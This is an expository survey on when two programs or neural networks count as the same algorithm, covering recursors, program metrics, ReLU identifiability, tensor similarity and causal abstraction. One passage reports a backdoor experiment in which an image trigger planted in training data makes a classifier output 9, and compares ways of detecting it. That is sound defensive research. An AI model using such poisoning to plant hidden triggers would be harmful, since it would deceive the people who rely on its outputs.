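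Moschovakis calls the mathematical object behind such a system of equations a recursor. Two recursors express the same algorithm if we can turn one into the other by reordering the equations and relabelling the values one for one. A and C fail this test, because C's counts 0, 2 and 4 would all have to be relabelled as A's 0. A program that computes the same intermediate result twice also counts as a different algorithm from one that computes it once and reuses it. Moschovakis accepts this and calls reusing the result an optimization, but adds that practical applications need looser relations.

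In *Algorithms vs. Machines*, Blass and Gurevich replied that a distributed kind of abstract state machine can describe mergesort at its natural level of detail. *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms* (2020) brings the two approaches closer by adding recursion to Gurevich's machines, which can then compute every function that Moschovakis's programs can. But the two approaches may still differ on which programs express the same algorithm.

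Bergstra and Middelburg work with much simpler programs, which take a fixed number of bits as input and give a fixed number as output. The programs set and read one-bit registers and can jump forward but not back, so they have no loops. Two programs are equivalent if a series of the following changes leads from one to the other:

- replacing a program with one that produces the same behaviour when it runs;
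- exchanging the roles of 0 and 1 in a working register;
- renumbering the working registers;
- swapping two consecutive instructions whose order never matters.

A version of A that stores 1 for "even so far" instead of "odd so far" therefore expresses the same algorithm. Bergstra and Middelburg prove that equivalent programs compute the same function in the same number of steps.

Bergstra and Middelburg also tried a looser relation, which compares only what programs do on the inputs they can receive. Consider a program that checks whether its input makes a certain logical formula true, and suppose no input does. The program always outputs 0. If we replace every instruction that writes a 1 to the output with one that writes a 0, nothing changes on any input, because the program never reaches those instructions. The looser relation therefore treats the original program as the same algorithm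 as one that can only output 0. They find this unacceptable, because an algorithm can provide for cases that never occur. They don't think their stricter relation fully captures the intuitive idea either, and suggest that different relations may capture it to different degrees.

### Measuring distance between programs

If sameness comes in degrees, it might be better to measure how far apart two programs are. Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, proposes a way to do this. It uses transformations that accept any program and return one that computes the same function. The complexity K(s) of a transformation s is roughly the length of the shortest description of a program that carries it out. A chain of transformations from program P to program Q costs as much as its most complex step, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest chain:

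d(P, Q) = the minimum, over all chains s₁, …, sₙ from P to Q, of max(K(s₁), …, K(sₙ)).

For example, a chain whose steps have complexities 5, 8 and 5 has complexity 8, not 18. Repeating a simple change a thousand times is no more complex than making it once.

Any two programs for the same function can be connected by copying one into the other and switching to the copy, but the switch requires a complex transformation. Suppose every program has a spare compartment for code that doesn't run. We could copy Q into P's spare compartment one character at a time, then flip a switch so that Q runs instead of P. The copying is simple and allowed. But a transformation must preserve the function of every program, and flipping the switch would change the function of any program whose two compartments compute different functions. No procedure can check in general whether they do, so a transformation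 that flips the switch only when it is safe must contain information about which programs are equivalent, which makes it complex.

Doubrovinski proves that programs for the same function can be arbitrarily far apart. If there were a maximum distance, a finite set of transformations could reach all these programs from a single one. A computer could then list every program for the function by trying all combinations of these transformations, but such a list is known to be impossible to compute.

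The metric measures a chain of transformations by its largest step, so small distances don't add up. For any cut-off, being within that distance is therefore transitive. This avoids the sorites paradox, but only by accepting its conclusion. For example, a simple transformation can recognize quicksort programs written in a standard form and add two to the number of elements used to choose the first pivot. Repeating it leads from the median of three to the median of the whole list, so the metric places the first and last programs close together.

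The metric is also of little use for comparing textbook algorithms. Short programs are never far apart, because a transformation can contain both programs and replace one with the other. Technical choices, such as how to number the programs, can also change the distances by up to an additive constant, which could be larger than the difference between two sorting methods. For functions defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can approximate the distances, even if it can find out which programs halt. Doubrovinski leaves open whether this is the only metric that meets a few natural conditions.

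### Applying these ideas to trained networks

The arguments about purposes and chains also apply to networks, since they don't depend on source code. The definitions are harder to apply. Blass and colleagues warn that a low-level program can be so detailed that nobody can recognize its algorithm. The weights of a trained network are like such a program, and there is no high-level version to compare them with.

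Moschovakis's definition also requires a set of given operations, and whether two networks count as implementing the same algorithm depends on how large those operations are, as it did with Pylyshyn's primitive operations. If we choose a large operation, such as comparing two bits, we first have to show that a group of units performs it, and the definition doesn't provide a way to show this.

Bergstra and Middelburg's relation is the easiest to adapt to neural networks, at least those without loops. Hidden units replace working registers, so renumbering registers corresponds to swapping units along with their connections. Swapping independent instructions corresponds to computing the units of a layer in a different order. But activations are usually not single bits, and networks often spread information over many units, so we would have to count many more changes as preserving the algorithm.

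The definitions can also disagree about simple cases. Yanofsky (2017), in *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist*, notes that combining a Turing machine with one that only copies its input produces a different machine that computes the same function. Adding a layer that passes all its values on unchanged likewise produces a different network with the same function. Yanofsky's rules ignore such a step, but Bergstra and Middelburg's relation would separate the two networks because one takes more steps.

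Doubrovinski's metric fails to separate small networks that compute the same function. Take networks with four input bits and weights of limited precision. A computer can list them all in order and test each one on all sixteen inputs. A short transformation can then replace any network with the next one on the list that computes the same function, and another can return to the previous one. Together they connect every pair of networks with the same function, so no two are far apart. Doubrovinski describes a similar problem for mathematical proofs, which a computer can also list, and suggests excluding transformations that rely on such searches. To use the metric for networks, we would also have to decide which transformations to allow.

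## Same input-output function and same weights as criteria

Two of the four criteria from the opening section, same weights and same function, can be applied without choosing basic operations or a level of detail. Requiring the same weights separates networks that plainly run the same algorithm, while requiring only the same function groups together networks that plainly don't.

### Changes to the weights that leave the computation alone

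Most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, like those in the four-bit parity network. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs, sometimes with a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For example, a unit might compute max(0, x1 − x2). If we multiply both of its input weights by 3, its output is always three times the old value. If we also multiply its output weight by 1/3, the next layer receives exactly what it received before. This is like giving a length in feet instead of yards, and any other positive factor would work too.

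Reordering a hidden layer's units, as in the earlier swap of two, also leaves the input-output function unchanged, and ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Under a strict weight criterion, every reordering or rescaling would be a new algorithm. A more sensible criterion is whether two networks have the same weights apart from these changes.

### Recovering the weights from the function

If two ReLU networks compute the same function, their weights often have to match in this looser sense. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed how to work out a network's weights just by querying its outputs. If the network has two inputs, we can picture its output as a surface made of flat pieces, with a crease wherever a unit switches between zero and a positive value. The creases of first-layer units are straight lines, and the equation of each line gives the unit's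 weights up to a constant factor. The crease of a later unit bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier one, because the earlier unit starts or stops contributing there. We can work out the weight between the two units from the size of the bend.

The method requires every switch to change the slope of the output and the creases of any two connected units to cross. When both conditions hold, the function determines the number of units, their arrangement and their weights, except for networks that random weights have zero probability of producing. In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

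Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved a more general result in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. Every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that the function determines, up to reordering and rescaling. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the region is.

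*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives bounds on the size of this set for networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. With ten units in each hidden layer and at least ten inputs, the set contains between 99.0% and 99.5% of all weight settings.

Deeper networks seem to have more redundancy. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures and estimated the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights could alter each network's function. A network that reaches the maximum number probably has no redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling. Among networks with four layers of weights, 25% reached the maximum when every layer had 5 units, 48% when every layer had 10, and 66% when every layer had 15. With six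 layers of weights, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. These percentages may be too low, because the researchers measured the effects on only a sample of inputs. Training might also change them.

The extra redundancy has several causes. A unit may never become active, in which case small changes to its weights don't matter. Two connected units may never be active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect. A later layer may also erase a distinction that an earlier one made. Here is a simplified version of a case that Gegenfurtner and colleagues analyse:

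- In one network, the first unit computes h = max(0, x + 1) and the second computes max(0, h − 2).
- In another, the first unit computes h = max(0, x + 2) and the second computes max(0, h − 3).

Both networks output max(0, x − 1) for every x. But on x = −1.5, the first unit's activation is 0 in one network and 0.5 in the other, and rescaling can't turn 0 into 0.5. Few people would call these different algorithms, so matching weights is too strict a criterion even when it allows for reordering and rescaling. Removing spare units doesn't always solve the problem. Grillo and Montúfar found such redundancy even in networks where removing any unit changes the function.

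### Networks that agree on every input they receive

When the function does determine the weights, two networks with the same architecture and the same function must also compute it in the same steps. But the theorems assume that the networks agree on all real-valued inputs, including ones that never occur in the task, so networks that agree only on the task's inputs may still use different algorithms. The following two small networks, each with two hidden units, both compute whether two bits differ.

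| x1, x2 | max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) | max(0, x1 + x2) − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The first network compares the bits, and the second counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. They give the same output for all four pairs of bits but different outputs for (0.5, 0.5), which isn't a pair of bits. Language models also receive discrete inputs, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, so two of them could in principle give the same output for every possible text and still work differently.

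A more extreme example is a network that works as a lookup table for four-bit parity. The unit max(0, x1 − x2 + x3 + x4 − 2) outputs 1 on the string 1,0,1,1 and 0 on the other fifteen. The sum of eight such units, one for each string with an odd number of ones, is correct on all sixteen strings. This network stores a list of answers and computes no running parity, count or comparison of pairs, but under the same-function criterion it implements the same algorithm as networks A, B and C.

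### How hard it is to check that two functions are equal

There are only sixteen four-bit inputs to test, but each additional bit doubles the number. No amount of testing can cover all real-valued inputs. We can instead combine the two networks into one that computes the difference between their outputs, and try to prove that this difference is always zero.

With one hidden layer, this is easy. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) explains that each unit then creases the output along a single flat surface. It is enough to check that the creases from units with the same surface cancel out, and that the remaining function is zero at a few points.

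Deciding whether two networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function is coNP-complete. If they differ, someone can prove it with evidence that is quick to check. But no known method always confirms in a reasonable time that two networks are equal, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose output is positive only for inputs very close to bit strings that make the formula true. If no string does, the output is zero everywhere. A fast test of whether the network always outputs zero would therefore also determine whether the formula can be true, and no fast test for that is known.

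Sampling can also fail badly on these networks. Suppose the formula has ten variables and only one string makes it true. The network is then nonzero on less than one part in 25 billion of the inputs between 0 and 1, so a million random inputs would almost certainly all give zero.

Other versions of the problem are also hard. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it remains coNP-complete if the outputs only have to agree within a tolerance. According to *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), finding an input to which two classifiers give different labels is NP-complete. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) shows that, even when the inputs are bits, it is NP-hard to decide whether a yes-or-no network with a single hidden layer always outputs no. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network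 Verification* (2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, the worst-case running time must grow roughly like the size of the network raised to a power proportional to the number of inputs.

These results all concern the worst case. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give an efficient test of equality that works for almost all weights in networks with two hidden layers whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. The hard networks of Stargalla and colleagues fall outside this class because their first hidden layer has more than four units per input.

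### Tensor similarity

Polynomials are much easier to compare, because their coefficients determine them. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use this fact to compare networks without test data. Their measure, tensor similarity, applies to networks that multiply values together instead of using ReLUs or similar activation functions.

The basic component is a bilinear layer. Each of its hidden units computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, and each output is a weighted sum of these products. If L and R hold the weights of the two sums and D holds the output weights, the number

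A(k, i, j) = Σₕ D(k, h) · L(h, i) · R(h, j)

says how much the product of inputs i and j contributes to output k. The sum runs over the hidden units h. The array of all these numbers is the layer's weight tensor. An additional input that is always 1 provides the constant and linear terms.

Two different tensors can describe the same function. One layer might store the coefficient of xy under (x, y) and another under (y, x), though xy and yx are the same product. Symmetrisation removes this difference by replacing both entries with their average. Two layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal.

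Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖).

In the simplest version, ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries after symmetrisation, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. Scores range from −1 to 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the score is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. In another version, they weight the entries so that ⟨A, B⟩ equals the average agreement between the outputs over random inputs from a normal distribution. The score then summarises behaviour on infinitely many inputs, but they can calculate it from the networks' weights alone.

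The main tests of tensor similarity compared saved versions of a network from different points in its training. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize the digits 0 to 4 in photographs of house numbers, then one more digit at a time up to 9. It then trained without 9s, which made it forget that digit, and finally with 9s again. Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9s from those without. When only the part of the tensor that produces the output for 9 was compared, the version that had forgotten the digit resembled the versions that had never seen it. Comparing raw weights gave a much weaker signal, as did applying a standard measure of activation similarity to the outputs.

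In another experiment, they planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that a particular trigger sets off. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled them all as 9. The network classified 96% of stamped images as 9, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 85% for the training set and 81% for the test set. To measure how clearly each method separated the versions before and after the attack, they took the average similarity within each group and subtracted the average similarity between the groups.

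| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on stamped images worked best, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images, though less clearly.

The third experiment was about grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. A single bilinear layer learned addition modulo 113 over 100,000 training steps. The similarity scores divided its training into three phases: the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. They also showed that the network kept reorganising after its accuracy on new examples reached 100%.

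These experiments show that the measure detects changes in a function that ordinary tests can miss, but it can also detect differences that don't matter in practice. On a small task with nine kinds of input data, its correlation with the similarity of outputs was above 0.9 for eight kinds but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always −10. With that input fixed, many weights had no influence on the answer but still affected the score. The biggest limitation is that the measure doesn't apply to most current networks, because they aren't polynomials.

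### Two ways to compute 4xy

The measure can't verify whether two parts of networks "execute identical internal logic", although Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also claim that it can. For example, two bilinear layers can compute 4xy in different ways. One has a single unit that multiplies x by y, and its output weight is 4. The other has two units, which compute (x + y)² and (x − y)², and it subtracts the second from the first, so the squares of x and y cancel and leave 4xy.

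For x = 3 and y = 2, the first layer's unit holds 6, and the second layer's units hold 25 and 1. Both layers output 24. For x = 6 and y = 1, the first layer's unit still holds 6, but the second layer's units hold 49 and 25, so no relabelling of the first layer's value can produce the second layer's values.

The first layer's tensor has a 4 for the pair (x, y) and a 0 for (y, x). Symmetrisation replaces both with 2. The second layer's tensor already has a 2 for each, and its entries for x² and y² are 1 − 1 = 0. The symmetrised tensors are identical, so the score is 1. Without symmetrisation, it would be about 0.71. So for a single layer, tensor similarity compares functions, and the theorem about scores of 1 guarantees that it can't distinguish two methods of computing the same function.

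For networks with several layers, symmetrising the tensor of the whole network would take too much computation, so the algorithm symmetrises each layer separately. Suppose one network squares x and y in its first layer and multiplies the squares in its second, while another multiplies x by y and then squares the result. Both compute x²y², but the layer-by-layer formula gives them a score of 0. A score of 1 still guarantees that two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low score no longer shows that their functions differ. The score now depends partly on how a network divides the computation between its layers, though it is still the same whether a layer multiplies x by y directly or gets the product by subtracting two squares.

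## Causal abstraction: two networks that implement one high-level model

Tensor similarity can't distinguish the two methods of computing 4xy because it doesn't depend on the values inside a layer. The third criterion from the opening section involves those values, since it requires a shared causal model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions on both networks. The theory of causal abstraction defines "correctly predicts" exactly, and researchers developed this definition in several steps.

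### Exact transformations

Let M be a deterministic causal model, one whose rules involve no chance. Run(M) is the list of values its variables take when we start from the inputs and apply the rules in order. Mᵢ is M after a hard intervention i, which forces some variables to constants. Supplying an input is a hard intervention because it sets the input variables to constants. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each unit.

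Now take a low-level model L, such as a network, and a high-level model H, such as an algorithm. Comparing them requires two maps. The map τ turns the values of L's variables into values of H's variables, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if every intervention i in some chosen set satisfies

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both must give the same values. ω must also preserve inclusion, so if one low-level intervention includes another, the same must hold for their high-level counterparts.

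The earlier comparison of parity networks C (running count) and A (running parity) implicitly used this equation, with C as L, A as H, and τ reducing every count modulo 2. For example, setting C's third count to 1 and then applying τ gives the same parities as setting A's third parity to 1.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), for models that also include probabilities. They wanted to know when two models consistently describe the same system, such as a model of a process over time and a model of only the equilibrium it reaches. They offered no criterion for choosing among the possible transformations.

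Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that two models can satisfy the definition even if they have nothing in common. Suppose that only one background situation can occur and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Then any two models are exact transformations of each other, because τ can send every state of one to the single state the other ends up in.

Another of their examples allows real interventions. X1 causes X2 in one model, and the two variables are independent in the other. Suppose we may intervene on the first model only by setting X1, and on the second only by setting both variables to the same value. In either case both variables end up with the value we chose, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X1 affects X2 in only one of them. This is possible because ω pairs setting one variable with setting two, while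 τ leaves all values as they are. Beckers and Halpern therefore required τ to determine ω. They also required every state of H to correspond to some state of L, so that the high-level model can't be the more detailed one.

### Constructive abstraction

The strictest definition Beckers and Halpern proposed is constructive abstraction. Each variable of H has its own group of variables in L, the groups don't overlap, and the values in a group determine the value of its high-level variable. H ignores any variables in L that belong to no group. H must also correctly predict what happens when we intervene on whole groups.

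They illustrate the idea with 99 voters in three groups of 33. The high-level model records only how many votes each group casts for a proposition. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing that group's total, but fixing only the third voter's vote has no counterpart in the high-level model, so the definition places no constraint on it.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) breaks every mapping of this kind into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging some of a variable's values. Converting C's counts to A's parities mostly takes the third operation, which merges the counts 0, 2 and 4.

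These operations don't always produce a valid abstraction, and one of the paper's examples seems to fail. A network receives two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Its hidden units compute max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1) and x1 + x2, and it outputs half their sum, which equals the larger number. Geiger and colleagues drop the third unit and merge the other two into a single bit, which is 1 if x1 is at least as large as x2 and 0 otherwise. The high-level model outputs x1 if the bit is 1 and x2 if it is 0.

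This model predicts the correct output on every ordinary run, but it can fail when we copy a value from one run into another. The first unit holds 4 on the inputs 5 and 1, and 3 on the inputs 4 and 1. If we copy the 3 into the run on 5 and 1, the bit is still 1, so the high-level model predicts 5. The network outputs half of 3 + 0 + 6, which is 4.5, because the rest of the network uses the size of the difference and the bit records only its sign.

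### The hierarchical-equality network

The four-bit network from the opening section passes the test. Geiger and colleagues use it for a task from psychology called hierarchical equality, which came up earlier: the answer is yes if two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this, while several other species have failed. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables:

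- B1 is 1 if x1 = x2, and otherwise 0.
- B2 is 1 if x3 = x4, and otherwise 0.
- The answer C is 1 if B1 = B2, and otherwise 0.

When the objects are bits, this is parity network B, the tree of pairs, with 0 and 1 exchanged.

Label the units of the network's first hidden layer h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), h3 = max(0, x3 − x4) and h4 = max(0, x4 − x3). The rest of the network computes

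g1 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4),
g2 = max(0, h3 + h4 − h1 − h2),
g3 = max(0, h1 + h2),
g4 = max(0, h3 + h4),
y = max(0, g1 + g2 − 0.99·g3 − 0.99·g4).

To match the algorithm to the network, we assign h1 and h2 to B1, and h3 and h4 to B2. Each of B1 and B2 is 1 if the two values assigned to it are equal. The answer C is 1 if y is 0. We drop g1 to g4. The table shows two ordinary runs and an interchange intervention that copies h3 and h4 from the second run into the first.

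| Run | h1 to h4 | g1 to g4 | y | Algorithm: B1, B2, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1,0,1,1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Input 0,0,1,0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Input 1,0,1,1 with h3 and h4 from 0,0,1,0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the last row, the weighted sum for y is −1.98, so y is 0 and the network's answer changes from "no" to "yes". The algorithm's answer also changes when we set B2 to its value on 0,0,1,0, because both variables are then 0.

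The mapping holds only for activations that the network can produce. If we set h1 and h2 to 1 and leave h3 and h4 at 0, the rule that B1 is 1 if h1 and h2 are equal gives B1 = 1. B2 is also 1, so the algorithm outputs "yes". But y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". No input makes h1 and h2 both 1, so the mapping can leave that combination undefined. Interchange interventions avoid this problem within each group because they copy only activations that occur on some input.

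In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues check a larger hand-built network that compares three kinds of shape instead of bits. It has 81 possible inputs. For each intermediate variable, there are 81², or 6,561, ways to choose an input to run and an input to copy the variable's value from. Changing both variables at once, each with a value copied from its own source input, gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

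### When variables share neurons

Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable, but many useful high-level variables depend on the same low-level ones. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object in the earth's gravity. Its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh, both depend on its mass m, so we can't divide mass, velocity and height into separate groups for the two energies. Trained networks have the same problem, because one neuron often contributes to several high-level variables.

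For such cases, Geiger and colleagues generalise interventions. A hard intervention replaces the rule that sets a variable with a constant, but theirs can replace it with a new rule built from the old one. Suppose a single variable holds the number 37. Fixing its tens digit at 5 gives 57, and the ones digit still depends on the input. We can treat the two digits as separate variables, although one variable holds both, because interventions on them obey the same laws as hard interventions. Fixing the tens and the ones gives the same result in either order, and fixing the tens a second time overrides the first.

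A translation goes further and replaces a model's variables with new ones that carry the same information. The map from old values to new ones must be invertible, so nothing is lost. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show why this matters with a small network that computes whether two bits are both 1. Its two hidden units are

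h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2,
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

which is the input rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers "yes" if h1 + h2 − 1.8 is positive, and it is right on all four inputs.

The network represents both input bits, x1 and x2, but neither is held in a single hidden unit. To test whether h1 holds the first bit, we run the network on 0,1 and copy in h1 from the run on 1,1. If h1 held the first bit, the answer would become "yes". But h1 is now 0.60 and h2 is 0.94, so h1 + h2 − 1.8 is negative and the answer stays "no". If we instead rotate the hidden values back by 20 degrees, the two new coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. Copying the first of them from the run on 1,1 and rotating forward again gives h1 + h2 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the answer becomes "yes".

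H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. Geiger and colleagues use this definition to state a principle they call "No Computation without Abstraction": a system implements a computation only if the computation is an abstraction under translation of that system. The principle applies to both brains and networks. It makes precise the idea, which they trace to Chalmers and others, that an implementation mirrors the causal structure of a computation.

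The principle states a necessary condition. It is compatible with limiting which translations are allowed, and with the view that a system computes only if its internal states also represent the right things. They plausibly do in the four-bit network, because the units h3 and h4 carry information about whether x3 and x4 match, the later layers use that information, and it can be wrong. In the last row of the table, h3 and h4 encode a difference between two bits that are both 1.

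### Testing trained networks

For a trained network, nobody knows the right mapping in advance and an exact match is unlikely, so researchers measure interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). They choose a base input to run and one or more source inputs to copy from, perform the matching intervention on the network and on the algorithm, and compare the outputs. IIA is the share of these trials in which the outputs agree. If the base and the sources are always the same input, the copying changes nothing and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

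Earlier work by Geiger and others looked for a mapping by trying out groups of neurons. The 2023 paper on finding alignments replaces this search with distributed alignment search, or DAS, which learns a rotation R of a layer's activations. Let h(b) be the layer's activations on the base input and h(s) its activations on the source. Let P be the operation that keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to a variable and sets the others to zero. DAS replaces the activations with

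R⁻¹[(1 − P)·R·h(b) + P·R·h(s)],

so that the assigned coordinates come from the source and the rest from the base. The network then continues from there. DAS adjusts R by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks, until the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network with three hidden layers that had learned hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of random numbers, and the network gave perfect answers even for objects that were not in its training data. They compared the full algorithm with two alternatives that also solve the task. One computes only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the last step. The other stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer. Guessing would give an IIA of about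 0.5.

| Intermediate variables | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Nearest mapping without rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First pair's relation | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network matched the algorithm only after rotation, so anyone who had looked only at groups of neurons would have concluded that it worked differently. The first rival's high score is expected, since that rival is the full algorithm without B2. In the second layer, the best score for both relations was 0.67, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine them.

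Two networks can match the same algorithm perfectly even when one stores two words and the other stores only the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi". Using DAS, they found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then split the variable's coordinates and found that they could swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT was storing the two words side by side, and nothing showed that it had worked out their relation at that point. The same check on the hierarchical-equality network scored only 0.51, so that network did encode the relation.

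IIA is also a weaker test than the definition, because it compares only outputs. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety website, Erik and coauthors describe an extreme case, a network whose output never changes. Any algorithm with the same constant output scores 100%, whatever steps it contains. They also show that changing one variable at a time isn't enough. If several copies of a computation vote on the answer, changing one copy never changes the result, so an algorithm that gives the copies quite different jobs can pass unless the test changes several at once.

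Rotation is a simple way to map a network's activations to high-level variables, and most work on language models assumes that rotations or other linear maps are enough. Geiger and colleagues cite an exception in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector, so no rotation puts symbol and position into separate coordinates. More flexible maps would reveal such variables, but they also make the test easier to pass. Even a rotation can raise the score of an untrained network if its hidden layer is large enough.

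### Equivalence relative to a stated model

The definitions so far relate one network to one algorithm. The simplest way to extend them to pairs is to choose a model H and call two networks equivalent relative to H if both implement it. The networks may use different rotations or groups of neurons, as long as H correctly predicts the effects of interventions on each.

This relation is transitive. If N1 and N2 both implement H, and N2 and N3 both implement H, then N1 and N3 both implement H. It avoids the sorites paradox because every comparison uses the same H. However, it only separates networks that implement H from those that don't. The earlier parity networks A and C match when H tracks the running parity, but not when H tracks the running count.

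To classify networks more finely, we need a list of models. We can then put two networks in the same class if they implement exactly the same models on the list, which is also a transitive relation. Suppose the list contains the running parity, the running count and the tree of pairs. A implements only the running parity, B implements only the tree of pairs, and C implements both the running parity and the running count, so all three are in different classes. We still have to decide which models belong on the list.

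One model on such a list can be an abstraction of another. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) shows that, under its definition, an abstraction of an abstraction is also an abstraction. A network that implements a detailed model therefore also implements every abstraction of that model, and two networks that are equivalent relative to the detailed model are equivalent relative to the coarser ones. The reverse doesn't hold, as A and C show. The paper also treats all the causal models that implement a given model as a single mathematical collection. For a model H, this collection is the class of networks that are equivalent relative to H.

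Whether two networks implement the same high-level model also depends on the definition of "implement". Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report no consensus among researchers on which of several related definitions suits which situation, and add a stricter one. Constructive abstraction requires the results of interventions to agree between the high-level and low-level models. Their mechanism-level version also requires each high-level rule to correspond to its own combination of low-level rules. Two networks could be equivalent relative to H under the usual definition while only one meets the stricter standard.

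### Sharing some model is not transitive

If we count two networks as running the same algorithm when they share some high-level model, rather than a particular H, we should at least require that model to be non-trivial, meaning that it has an intermediate variable. Otherwise every pair of networks that compute the same function would qualify, because they share the model that goes straight from inputs to output. Even with this requirement, the relation isn't transitive, and four-bit parity provides a counterexample.

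The parity of two bits x and y, written x ⊕ y, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Besides A and B, we consider a network D that keeps a running parity as A does, but reads the bits from right to left.

| Network | Intermediate variables | Values on 1,0,1,1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, left to right | x1; x1 ⊕ x2; x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ x3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B, tree of pairs | x1 ⊕ x2; x3 ⊕ x4 | 1, 0 |
| D, right to left | x4; x3 ⊕ x4; x2 ⊕ x3 ⊕ x4 | 1, 0, 0 |

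The comparison keeps inputs and outputs fixed, so x1 in the high-level model must be x1 in every network. Otherwise we could turn D into A by renaming the inputs. The comparison also allows only constructive abstraction, without translation, because unrestricted translation could make almost any network match any algorithm for the task.

A and B share the model from the opening section, with the intermediate variable m = x1 ⊕ x2 and the output m ⊕ x3 ⊕ x4. In each network, we assign m to the variable that holds x1 ⊕ x2 and drop the rest. If we force this variable to 0 or 1, both networks produce the output the model predicts. B and D share a different model, with the intermediate variable n = x3 ⊕ x4 and the output x1 ⊕ x2 ⊕ n.

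A and D share no model with an intermediate variable. Suppose they did, and call the variable M.

1. In A, M corresponds to one or more of the running parities. Let p be the last of these. Once we force the group to chosen values, A's output is p combined with the bits it hasn't read yet, so changing p changes the output.
2. The high-level model has to predict that output from the inputs and the value of M alone. Two settings of the group with different values of p must therefore give M different values.
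3. Every running parity in A includes x1. In an ordinary run, flipping x1 flips p, so it must also change M.
4. In D, M corresponds to one or more of D's intermediate variables. D computes all of these before it reads x1, so flipping x1 can't change M.

The high-level model gives M a single value for each input, so steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. A and D share only their function, although each shares a non-trivial model with B.

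Transitivity also failed in the quicksort example, but through many small changes that people were willing to overlook. Here both matches are exact, and transitivity fails because the high-level model changes between them, from the parity of the first two bits to the parity of the last two.

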